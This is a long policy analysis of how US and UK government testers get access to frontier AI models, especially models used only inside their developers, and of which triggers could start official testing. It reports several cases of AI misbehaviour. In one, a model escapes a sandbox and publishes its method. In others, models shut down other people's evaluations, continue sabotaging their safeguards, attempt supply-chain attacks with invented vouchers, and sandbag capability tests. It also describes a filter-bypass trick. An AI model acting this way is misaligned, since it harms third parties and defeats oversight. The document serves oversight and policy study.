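In October, outside experts still had only the order to work from. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch an error. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and MIT, check the evaluation standards, while the government keeps the final decision. She accepts that this would take extra time and money, but argues that the centres already have the secure facilities, staff and contracts.

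Her objection is about covered models in general, but it is stronger for internal-only ones. If the NSA wrongly decided that a model fell below the threshold, independent researchers could test the model and might discover the mistake, but only if the developer released it.

Later federal initiatives have not filled the gap. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI work, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the appointment but complained that nobody knew whether the role would include "reviewing the most advanced models", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. On 9 October the task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The government could learn about an internal-only model from such a report after something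 went wrong, but the report would not give testers access to the model.

The companies that signed the White House Accord in September made commitments that could cover models they use internally. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines they later agreed with officials. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls, including ones to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". A committee of its board should meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. In the White House's summary, none of these commitments depends on a model being released, and an auditor who followed the wording closely would want to look at internal models first. But the accord is voluntary, each company hires its own auditor,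 and government testers are not given access to anything.

### The basis of British access

Britain's access grew out of international summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments and leading developers agreed that governments should take part in testing frontier models before and after release. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they agreed to assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training.

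The Seoul wording covers models that never leave the company, since every model has a training stage. However, it commits the company to assessing its models itself. The company may consider evaluations by governments and other outsiders, but it does not promise to give them access. A developer could fully meet the commitment for an internal-only model without telling UK AISI that the model existed.

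The US and UK governments also signed a partnership on AI safety testing in April 2024. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* describes it as a memorandum between the two institutes to work towards a common approach to testing. The institutes planned at least one joint exercise, on a publicly accessible model rather than an internal-only one. The partnership helped them share methods and findings, but no developer was a party to it, so it could not oblige a company to show a model to either government.

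The British government has since signed memoranda with individual developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. These set up broad partnerships that cover security and other matters, such as the use of AI in public services. They are not legally binding, and testing still requires the developer's consent.

UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test a range of models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute had tested one of these models, OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra, before its release.

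De Zoete's phrase describes choosing models by capability. That would be a more useful basis for testing than release, because the next jump in capability could well come in an internal-only model. But the phrase covers only a range of models, and the institute can select a model that makes such a jump only if it learns about it. Mint describes the usual practice as voluntary testing before public release, and no public British text gives the institute a right to test models outside that practice.

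In the same letter, De Zoete acknowledged that UK AISI had not received Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's newest model with advanced cyber capabilities. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, so it was unreleased but not internal-only. If trust did not get the institute a model that outsiders were already using, it seems unlikely to get the institute one used only inside its developer.

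### The American request to test first

A report on 24 September gave a wider explanation: the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The story comes from Politico, which cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Most other accounts repeat Politico's. The main independent support is a British official's confirmation to Bloomberg, which Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* relays. Because it has both US and British sources, the report is probably accurate in outline.

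The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models, and said that this was "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with Business Standard's description of a change of policy, or with UK AISI's testing of Astra before its release. American testers may have seen Astra first, in which case the policy was about the order of testing and the British could still test models after the Americans. The published accounts do not show whether this is what happened.

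It is also uncertain how much the request influenced Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1. Mint wrote that Anthropic appeared to be following the request. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation for withholding the model. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, Kelly (2026) reported that Anthropic twice declined to submit a model within a month, but the other accounts mention only Mythos 5.1.

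The policy lasted less than three weeks after it became public. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US had reversed it and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies had commented by then. The British government confirmed the outcome the next day, when Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in a speech that Britain had worked with the US to keep its access to the most powerful models "before they are released".

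NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Narayan was asked how long this would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation.

For internal-only models, the episode means Britain needs the US government's consent as well as the developer's. The American concern was foreign access to new models from US companies, which would apply at least as strongly to a model with no release date as to one about to go on sale. An American developer that wanted to show UK AISI such a model might therefore have to consider the US government's reaction as well as its own interests. The October reversal eases that problem for now, but Narayan announced it in terms of release, and nothing in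 the public accounts extends it to models that developers intend to use only internally.

The table shows how each text applies to a model that only its developer's staff use. A text "reaches" such a model if it provides for official testers to examine the model or, in the case of the designation clause, to classify it.

| Agreement or text | Trigger | Models covered | Reach to internal-only models |
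|---|---|---|---|
| US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 (since renegotiated) | Public release, with access before and after it | "Major new models" | Yes if a release is planned; otherwise unclear, probably no |
| US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Public availability, with evaluation before and after it | AI models, with no further definition in public | Yes if a release is planned; otherwise unclear |
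| Renegotiated US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, by May 2026 | Evaluation before public availability; changes not listed | Not specified in public | Yes if a release is planned; otherwise unclear |
| Executive Order 14409, designation clause | The developer asks for a determination | Models under development | Yes, for classification only |
| Executive Order 14409, access clause | Planned release to other trusted partners, up to 30 days ahead | Covered frontier models | No, unless such a release is planned |
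| Voluntary framework under the order, August 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unclear |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Stages of a model's life, including training | Frontier models of the companies that signed | No, because the company does the assessment |
| UK AISI's arrangements with developers | The developer's consent, usually ahead of a release | A range of models that mark jumps in capability | Unclear |

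## What government testers have been given, and when

Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer can give official testers more than the texts describe. Officials might therefore already be testing internal-only models, though no published text clearly provides for it. Public accounts of named tests include fairly detailed findings but much less about when the testers first got the model. We would need that date to compare their access with that of the developer's staff.

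### The joint tests of late 2024

The US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarises the results in biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards.

The model solved 32.5% of the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best older model. It solved 36% of the British institute's easier "apprentice" challenges, compared with 29% for the best older model. The American institute also asked it to improve small machine-learning models, on a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the most that humans had achieved. It averaged 57%, and the next best model averaged 48%. Both institutes could routinely get around its safeguards.

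In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes then called themselves, say they had a "limited period of access" but not how many days it lasted. They first ran the tests on a practice set of tasks and checked the results for faults in their own set-up. Then they adjusted the prompts, ran the full set and wrote up what they found. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release, but warned readers not to treat these findings as a sign that the model was safe to release. They wrote that more time would have allowed firmer conclusions.

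The test of OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024, followed the same pattern but did not cover safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45% of the American hacking challenges, including three in cryptography that no other model in the comparison had solved. It scored 50% on the British software engineering tasks, compared with 67% for the best older model. This may be partly because the testers had received a version that had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. They built workarounds, and cautioned that a better-tuned version might score higher. This problem is probably common when testers get a model early, since early checkpoints are likely to be rough.

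Experts from the NSA and CISA helped with the American hacking tests of o1. Both agencies therefore had some practice with unreleased models well before President Trump's order assigned them to work on the framework for covered models.

The release dates of Sonnet and o1 are public, but the dates when government access and internal use began are not. So we can't work out whether government testers got access to either model a week after the developers' staff did or several months after.

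### Work that did not wait for a launch

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the better dates. In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in two upcoming products, GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, the second of which can operate a computer for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is dated 17 July. If the product came out that day, UK AISI had started about seven to eleven weeks earlier. GPT-5 followed in August.

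The testers also got much more access than customers do. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only versions of its models, and the written reasoning of the models it uses as safety monitors. It switched off some protections on request so that the testers could attack the others separately. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its products, its enforcement and the training of its filters in response.

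CAISI also had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but used it mainly to understand how the system worked, and attacked the product after its release. It found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. An outsider who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the agent's user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

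Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes access "at various stages of model development" but doesn't date any of it. Both institutes tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block attempts to get around a model's rules. The tests covered models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. Anthropic supplied everything from unprotected models to fully protected ones, along with design documents and the filters' live scores. The testers found that falsely claiming a human had reviewed the material could get it past the filters. Another attack led Anthropic to rebuild part of its safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability.

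OpenAI says it deliberately did not tie the British work to a particular launch. The work is evidence that an official tester and a developer can collaborate for months on unfinished systems. But most of it concerned protections against misuse by customers, in products about to be released to them. An internal-only model has no customers, and the developer's staff may use it without those protections. The working arrangements would therefore be easier to apply to such a model than the tests would.

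### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available, largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company gave the model to selected organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of hacking test. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker has to link many steps. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3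 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. Neither range had defenders, so the results don't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

The institute then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Testing only the first checkpoint would have missed the model's ability to finish Cooling Tower.

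OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon came close to Mythos Preview's performance. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5 71.4% on the expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The latter is below the 73% that UK AISI first reported, perhaps because the institute had changed the tasks or how it averaged the results. That difference is larger than the gap between the two models, so the scores are weak evidence of which is better at hacking.

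Mythos Preview is also the model whose timeline we can reconstruct most completely, using Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long safety document released with the announcement.

Anthropic had let staff use versions of earlier models as soon as they passed the company's tests during training. Mythos Preview looked so capable in training that the company added a 24-hour review first. During the review, only a small group had the model, while specialists ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. The assessments included replaying a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers and trying to get the model to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. The specialists found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic opened the model to wider internal use on 24 February.

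Anthropic acknowledges that its review missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only afterwards. The automated tests imitated long working sessions poorly, and the behaviour was rare enough that a day of testing by a few people was unlikely to reveal it. Staff recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sandbox. It did so and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. In another, a version asked to stop one evaluation also shut down everyone else's similar evaluations.

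Anthropic doesn't say when a government first got access to the model. It says that it gave the model to outside groups "including government organizations" and used their results in its risk assessment, but it doesn't name any agency. It also describes an unnamed tester who ran an early snapshot on private cyber ranges. The snapshot was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, but it failed on a range with industrial equipment. These results match the British ones so closely that the tester was probably UK AISI, which also calls its first round of work "pre-deployment testing". UK AISI therefore almost certainly had the model before 7 April, but we don't know how many days or weeks before.

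MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had confirmed discussions with US officials about the model. Those discussions could have included a test, or only a briefing.

| Event | Date | Days after wider internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 24-hour review | Exact day unknown, no later than 24 February 2026 | Before it began |
| Wider internal use | 24 February 2026 | 0 |
| First outside pilot users | Unknown | Unknown |
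| First government access | Unknown, almost certainly before 7 April 2026 | Unknown, almost certainly under 42 |
| Release to partners | 7 April 2026 | 42 |
| UK AISI's access to a newer checkpoint | Unknown, after its first report | More than 42 |
| Public release | None planned as of 7 April 2026 | None |

Anthropic's staff therefore had the model for six weeks before its partners did. It was internal-only for less than that, because some outside pilot users tried early versions. Executive Order 14409 did not exist yet, but if its 30-day window had applied, the government could have had the model from 8 March, 12 days after the staff. For GPT-4, the same calculation gives a gap of about five months. The gap is shorter for Anthropic's model only because Anthropic moved more quickly from internal use to a partner release.

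Earlier testing might not have revealed the reckless behaviour. UK AISI's published tests measured whether the model could carry out an attack when told to, while most of the incidents at Anthropic involved actions nobody had asked for. Other outside tests did look at behaviour. In one, testers gave Mythos Preview the beginning of a record in which it was already sabotaging its safeguards, and it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. Anthropic doesn't say whether a government body ran that test.

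### Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

By the summer of 2026, official testers were seeing unrequested behaviour in their own tests. The AI Security Institute compared an old cyber range with a new one by testing seven models in 122 runs. It gave the agents live internet access and disabled the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do without them. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human rejected the code.

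The test set-up was partly at fault. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, points out that the testers had not explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. The institute has since changed its evaluation security. A developer with a powerful internal-only model could reasonably cite this episode as a reason to be careful about handing the model over.

Mythos 5 was available only to selected American organisations, so the British government was testing a model that no British company could use. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, from UK AISI. Ticong explains that Mythos 5.1 shares an underlying model with Claude Fable 5.1, which is on general sale, but does sensitive work that Fable blocks. UK AISI could therefore examine Fable 5.1 like any customer but still not see how the underlying model behaves without those blocks. As evidence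 of that behaviour, Ticong cites an Anthropic test in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, again with the filters against hacking switched off. It published results on 28 September 2026, 25 days after the rollout began. It tested for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. The attacks were simulated, and their targets were outside the task the testers had set. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

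By contrast, OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, based partly on its own simulation using coding tasks from inside the company. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol.

Both results could be correct. A model has little reason to attack anyone during most ordinary coding tasks, but plenty during a hard hacking task. A more capable model will also complete more of the attacks it starts. But someone who saw only OpenAI's simulation would have concluded that the newer model was safer to use inside the company, and the British test gives a reason to doubt that for at least some kinds of work. This is a good argument for letting outsiders choose some of the test conditions.

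The table covers the named models that official testers examined before the public could use them, or that the public never received.

| Model | Official testers | Government access began | Partner release | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | US and UK institutes | Unknown | Unknown | 22 October 2024 |
| o1 | US and UK institutes | Unknown | Unknown | 5 December 2024 |
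| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | CAISI and UK AISI | Unknown | Unknown | 2025 |
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI and UK AISI | May 2025 (UK); unknown (US) | Unknown | July 2025 |
| GPT-5 | UK AISI | May 2025 | Unknown | August 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI; others unnamed | Unknown, almost certainly before 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None planned at announcement |
| Claude Mythos 5 | UK AISI | Unknown | 2026, to selected US organisations | None |
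| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Unknown, before 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | September 2026 |

### "More than 40" evaluations

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, far more than this list contains. The first agreements were then about 20 months old, so CAISI averaged around two evaluations a month. The total doesn't necessarily mean that CAISI tested 40 models. The announcement mentions tests before release, assessments after release and other research together, and it is unclear which of them the total includes. It is also unclear whether CAISI would count tests of four versions of one company's filters as four evaluations or as one.

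The statement that some of the models "remain unreleased" shows that CAISI's access extends to unreleased models. It doesn't show that CAISI has tested a model with no planned release, because we don't know what the developers intended. For example, a model tested in April and planned for launch in June would still have been unreleased on 5 May, when NIST made the statement. Mythos Preview might be one of the models it refers to, though CAISI has not named it.

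UK AISI has gone slightly further by testing a model with no planned public release. When it received its newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had already announced that it would not release the model to the public. But the model already had outside users, and Anthropic had strong reason to want a respected institute to confirm how dangerous it was. Neither would necessarily be true of a model that a company kept to itself.

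### Finished models that OpenAI held back

Two OpenAI models would make better test cases. The first is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said on 28 September that the company had shelved the model after internal tests in which it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

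It is unclear whether any government body tested the model. While OpenAI planned to release it, the model fell within the ordinary terms of the company's agreement with CAISI, and an official test in September would not have been surprising. But OpenAI might just as easily have shelved the model before handing it over, which would have removed the usual reason to test it. UK AISI had less chance of testing it, because the White House was then asking OpenAI to withhold new models from the British until American officials had reviewed them.

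The second is the model behind a large collection of mathematics manuscripts, which The Next Web reported in October in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Here too, it is unclear whether official testers have seen the model. The official tests with published results concentrate on hacking, biology, safeguards and software, so a model known for its proofs is a less obvious candidate for testing. But a model that is good at mathematics could well be good at AI research, which both institutes have tested since 2024.

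None of the official tests described above involved either model. This is weak evidence that neither was tested, because the institutes don't publish everything. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings on Sonnet or o1, and CAISI has not named the models counted in its total. NIST also made its statement about unreleased models nearly five months before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the statement can't settle whether either model was tested.

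If a test of GPT-6.1 Astra came to light, it would show that government access can continue without a planned release only if it took place after OpenAI had shelved the model. A test before late September would be another case of testing ahead of a planned launch, though it would have given officials knowledge of a model that OpenAI then kept internal.

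## Choosing an event other than release to start a test

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the model, which the company calls Model 2, appears to be more powerful than Mythos, Anthropic's top model until then. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests several plausible reasons for holding it back: Model 2 may be specialised for work inside the company, it may be too dangerous to release, or Anthropic may worry that releasing it would speed up everyone else. Anthropic could still decide to release it, but Model 2 is a better example of a frontier model kept inside its developer than any publicly known a year earlier. An agreement that ties testing to release would not entitle officials to see it.

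Extending the agreements therefore requires another trigger, which will largely determine which models testers see. The five main candidates are an amount of training compute, a score in the developer's own tests, the start of wide internal use, the first use in AI research or with high autonomy, and a calendar date. The White House's unpublished framework might already use one of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with the group that had sued for them.

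### Training compute

An agreement could ask developers to notify testers when a model's training passes 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, used to measure computing), and to offer a checkpoint within two weeks. A 2023 federal reporting requirement, since revoked, also used a compute threshold.

The developer would know about this event well in advance because it has to set aside the chips. If it rents them, the cloud provider would probably know too. The trigger doesn't require the model to be used or released, so it would cover a research model like OpenAI's Internal Model 1 if the model were large enough.

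Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, as in the estimate Apollo used, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. A fixed threshold would soon miss models as capable as the ones it once covered. It also does not count the computing a model uses when it runs, although a model often does better on a hard problem if it has longer to work.

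A developer could stay under a threshold for training compute by stopping just short of it, by continuing to train an old model and counting only the new operations, or by training a small model to imitate a large one. The agreement could also count all the computing that went into a model's ancestors, but then nearly every new model at a frontier developer would exceed the threshold.

Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that officials can verify a mechanical threshold, but it may cover too many models or too few. Compute is probably most useful for giving early notice that a large model is coming.

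### A score in the developer's own tests

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies evaluate their models before internal deployment and set "tripwires", meaning results that commit the company to particular precautions. Companies would include these in their frontier safety policies, which many developers already use to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. A testing agreement could use the same idea. For example, it might give officials access within five working days after any version of a model solves half of an agreed set of expert hacking tasks with its safeguards off.

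This trigger is attractive because it depends on what the model can do. Anthropic tests how well a model could substitute for its researchers, and thezvi reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Only Model 2 would have reached a threshold of 60%. Mythos Preview would have reached a threshold of 52%, but the later Mythos 5 would not. An agreement would therefore need several such tests, since a newer model can score lower than an older one on any one of them.

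Only the developer's evaluation team would know that a model had passed the test, and only if they had run it. A developer could most easily avoid triggering government testing by postponing its own test, or by running it with poor tools and too little time. Kwon and Casper add that companies might train their models to get the desired result. The agreement would have to set the date and conditions of the developer's test as well as the score.

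Tests also become less useful as models improve. METR found that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become saturated by February 2026, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the results to be informative. Anthropic's finding about Claude Opus 4.6 therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It would be odd for a government's access to a model to depend on the opinions of 16 people who work for its developer.

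Stix and colleagues warn that a scheming model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. This trigger would then be least reliable for the models that testers most need to see. This is partly why they want experts to test for scheming itself before anyone uses a model internally.

### Wide internal use

METR's call for tests before wide internal use suggests this trigger. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, similarly proposes that whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it should write a risk report arguing that the model is safe to deploy. Both proposals are tied to the moment when the risks from internal use grow quickly, though neither is about government testers.

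That moment is hard to define. Kwon and Casper point out that new laws in California and New York refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company without saying whether this means many users, long use or heavy reliance on the results. They also doubt that there is always a single moment, since staff may begin with a few experiments and gradually come to depend on the model.

The case of Mythos Preview suggests that the problem is manageable. Anthropic had an approval step for wider internal use of the model, so that use has an exact start date. An agreement could require every developer to have such a step. Stix and colleagues propose a suitable arrangement, in which a team inside the company evaluates each model and an independent board then decides who may use it and for what, which would leave a record. They also suggest that officials could sit on the board once models become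 a national security concern, so the government would learn of each decision immediately.

A sample clause might give testers access at least seven days before more than 100 employees can use a model, or before agents running it do more than 1,000 hours of work in a week. The clause needs the limit on agents because twenty engineers could direct thousands of them and still count as twenty users. Kwon and Casper mention a limit on cumulative inference compute, the total computing a model uses while running, which they think would be harder to game. It would also cap how much a developer could do with a model before testers got access.

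A developer could still keep a model in a permanent "pilot" with 99 users, or describe its work as testing. The testing label would be hard to dispute, because a model that helps to build its successor is doing real work and research at the same time. A simpler agreement would ignore these labels and count all the time the model runs, except time spent on a fixed list of evaluations.

Even a well-drafted clause would miss the executive and handful of researchers in the Apollo scenario, who are too few to count as wide use unless they run many agents. It would also miss Internal Model 1, which misbehaved in training and evaluation.

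### AI research and high autonomy

Even a small group of users can matter a great deal because of what they let the model do. Stix and colleagues distinguish between permission to read a company's information, permission to write new code or tools, and permission to execute, which includes adding code to the company's systems without help. An agreement could give testers access before a model receives permission to execute on the systems that train or monitor AI models, unless a person must approve each step.

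This event would be fairly easy to date, because the engineers who grant permissions would know when it happened and their access-control software would probably record it. It would also come before the dangerous part of the loss-of-control scenario, even if only three researchers were using the model. Kwon and Casper discuss broader functional criteria, including whether the company relies on the model's work and whether the model runs with reduced safeguards. They consider these well targeted, but note that regulators can't easily check what the company reports.

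The clause that triggers a test has to be about what a model is permitted to do, because almost any new model would satisfy a clause about taking part in AI research. Claude already takes part in most of Anthropic's AI research. If every version triggered a test on its first day, the clause wouldn't help testers choose which version to examine.

A developer could have a person approve a model's work without really reviewing it, as when an engineer approves 500 code changes an hour. Stix and colleagues expect models to produce code faster than people can comfortably review it, so this could happen even if the developer isn't trying to avoid a test. The agreement could disregard approvals made above a certain rate.

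The trigger would miss a model that only reads and advises. Such a model could still be good at planning a cyberattack for an employee who wanted to carry one out.

### A fixed calendar

The parties could schedule tests by date instead of tying them to an event. On the first working day of each quarter, the developer would offer testers its most capable model, whether that model was on sale, in internal use or still in training. Everyone would know when a test was due, but testers would have to rely on the developer to identify its most capable model.

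In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR planned periodic company-wide assessments of loss-of-control risk, whereas earlier work had concentrated on single models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two such assessments, in February to March and August to October 2026. These were voluntary and METR is not a government body, but they show that outsiders can assess a company without waiting for a release.

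Anthropic's risk reports also follow a calendar. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, but expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. The public learned about Model 2 from the August report, which runs to 186 pages according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Because Model 2 had not been released, it would not have triggered a report tied to releases.

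Tests held on a fixed schedule can lag behind the models in use. The August report described the situation on 15 July, and thezvi comments that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but is now quite long. With quarterly tests, a developer could start using a model the day after one test and replace it before the next. Kwon and Casper say quarterly reports have a similar problem, because a model that a company assesses in January and adjusts daily in February may be quite different by March.

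A test of OpenAI starting on 1 July 2026 would have come 50 days after the first note in the package store and 11 days before agents gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face. That might have been early enough. But testers would have received Internal Model 1 only if the agreement covered models in training and OpenAI considered Internal Model 1 its best model.

A developer could interpret "best" as the model customers would like most and withhold one that is better at hacking. It could also finish training a model on 2 July and not be asked about it for nearly three months. Testers could address both problems by choosing from a full list of the developer's models on a random date each quarter, with a week's notice.

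Testing on a fixed schedule would also require enough staff. CAISI has agreements with five companies, so testing each one quarterly would mean 20 tests a year, compared with its average of about 24 evaluations of all kinds. This schedule would take up most of CAISI's present capacity unless it shortened its tests or received a larger budget.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on day 0, opens it to wide internal use on day 14 and plans to give it to partners on day 180. This timing is not extreme, since GPT-4 spent about as long inside OpenAI.

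If testers get access 30 days before the partner release, as Executive Order 14409 allows, they start on day 150. By then, the developer's staff have used the model for 136 days. If the developer postpones the release by 60 days, the test also starts 60 days later, and if it cancels the release, there is no test.

An internal-use trigger gives testers access by day 14. With a quarterly calendar, access can come much later. If the calendar covers only models in wide use, the worst case is a test date on day 13, because the next date comes around day 104, after 90 days of use. If it also covers models that have finished training, the worst case is a test date just before day 0, with the next around day 90, after 76 days of use.

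A common measure of AI progress is the length of task that models can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that this length was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(136/122), or about 2.2, during the testers' 136-day wait.

The factor of 2.2 describes progress at the frontier, not a change in the hypothetical model. By day 150, the developer might have another model in-house that could handle tasks twice as long. Testers would then be examining a model that staff had already stopped using for their hardest work.

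The doubling time is uncertain. UK AISI estimated 4.2 months using a stricter version of the measure, which gives growth by a factor of 2.1. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave 89 days for the period since 2024, which would mean a factor of 2.9. The trend since 2019 was closer to seven months, which would mean a factor of 1.6. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level by the spring of 2026. Nobody has measured the recent pace well, but a factor of about two is a reasonable guess.

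The table applies each trigger to the invented model and to two real ones.

| Trigger | When testers get the invented model | Internal Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before partner release | Day 150, or never if the developer cancels | No | No |
| Training compute | Before day 0, if the model is large enough | Unclear | Unclear |
| Developer's own tests | Within days of a high score | Probably, if OpenAI ran the tests during training | Yes, with a threshold of 60% on Anthropic's research test |
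| Wide internal use | By day 14 | No | Probably |
| AI research and high autonomy | When the model gets the permission | No, unless the clause covers training and evaluation | Probably |
| Quarterly calendar | By about day 104 | Possibly, if it covers models in training | Yes |

No trigger is sufficient alone, but the gaps differ, so using two together would work much better. Wide internal use seems the best main trigger, because testers would start before most of the exposure begins. Adding a quarterly date that includes models in training would cover research models, models used by small groups, and anything the developer had called a pilot. Test scores would still help, mainly in deciding how thorough each examination should be.

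### Telling testers that the model exists

A model's release is public, so if officials were supposed to test the model first and didn't, they know and can complain. Outsiders get no such signal when a developer's employees start using a model. For any trigger other than release, testers depend on the developer to tell them that the event has happened or, if tests follow a calendar, that there is a model to test.

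Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in the law. Officials may have the power to ask for details of a model, but they can't ask about a model they have never heard of. Voluntary agreements have the same problem and don't give officials that power. METR's *AI Action Plan comment* recommended that the US government prepare for a possible requirement to report training runs. Until there is such a requirement, testers can rely only on the developer's promise to tell them about a model.

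The promise should at least specify what the company will share. Stix and colleagues propose a "pre-internal-deployment system card", a document describing a model's capabilities that the company would share with selected officials before staff start using the model. A single page would be enough for a first notice. It could give the model's code name, the event that prompted the notice and its date, the main test scores, the number of users and agents, and any unusual permissions. Testers could then ask for the model itself.

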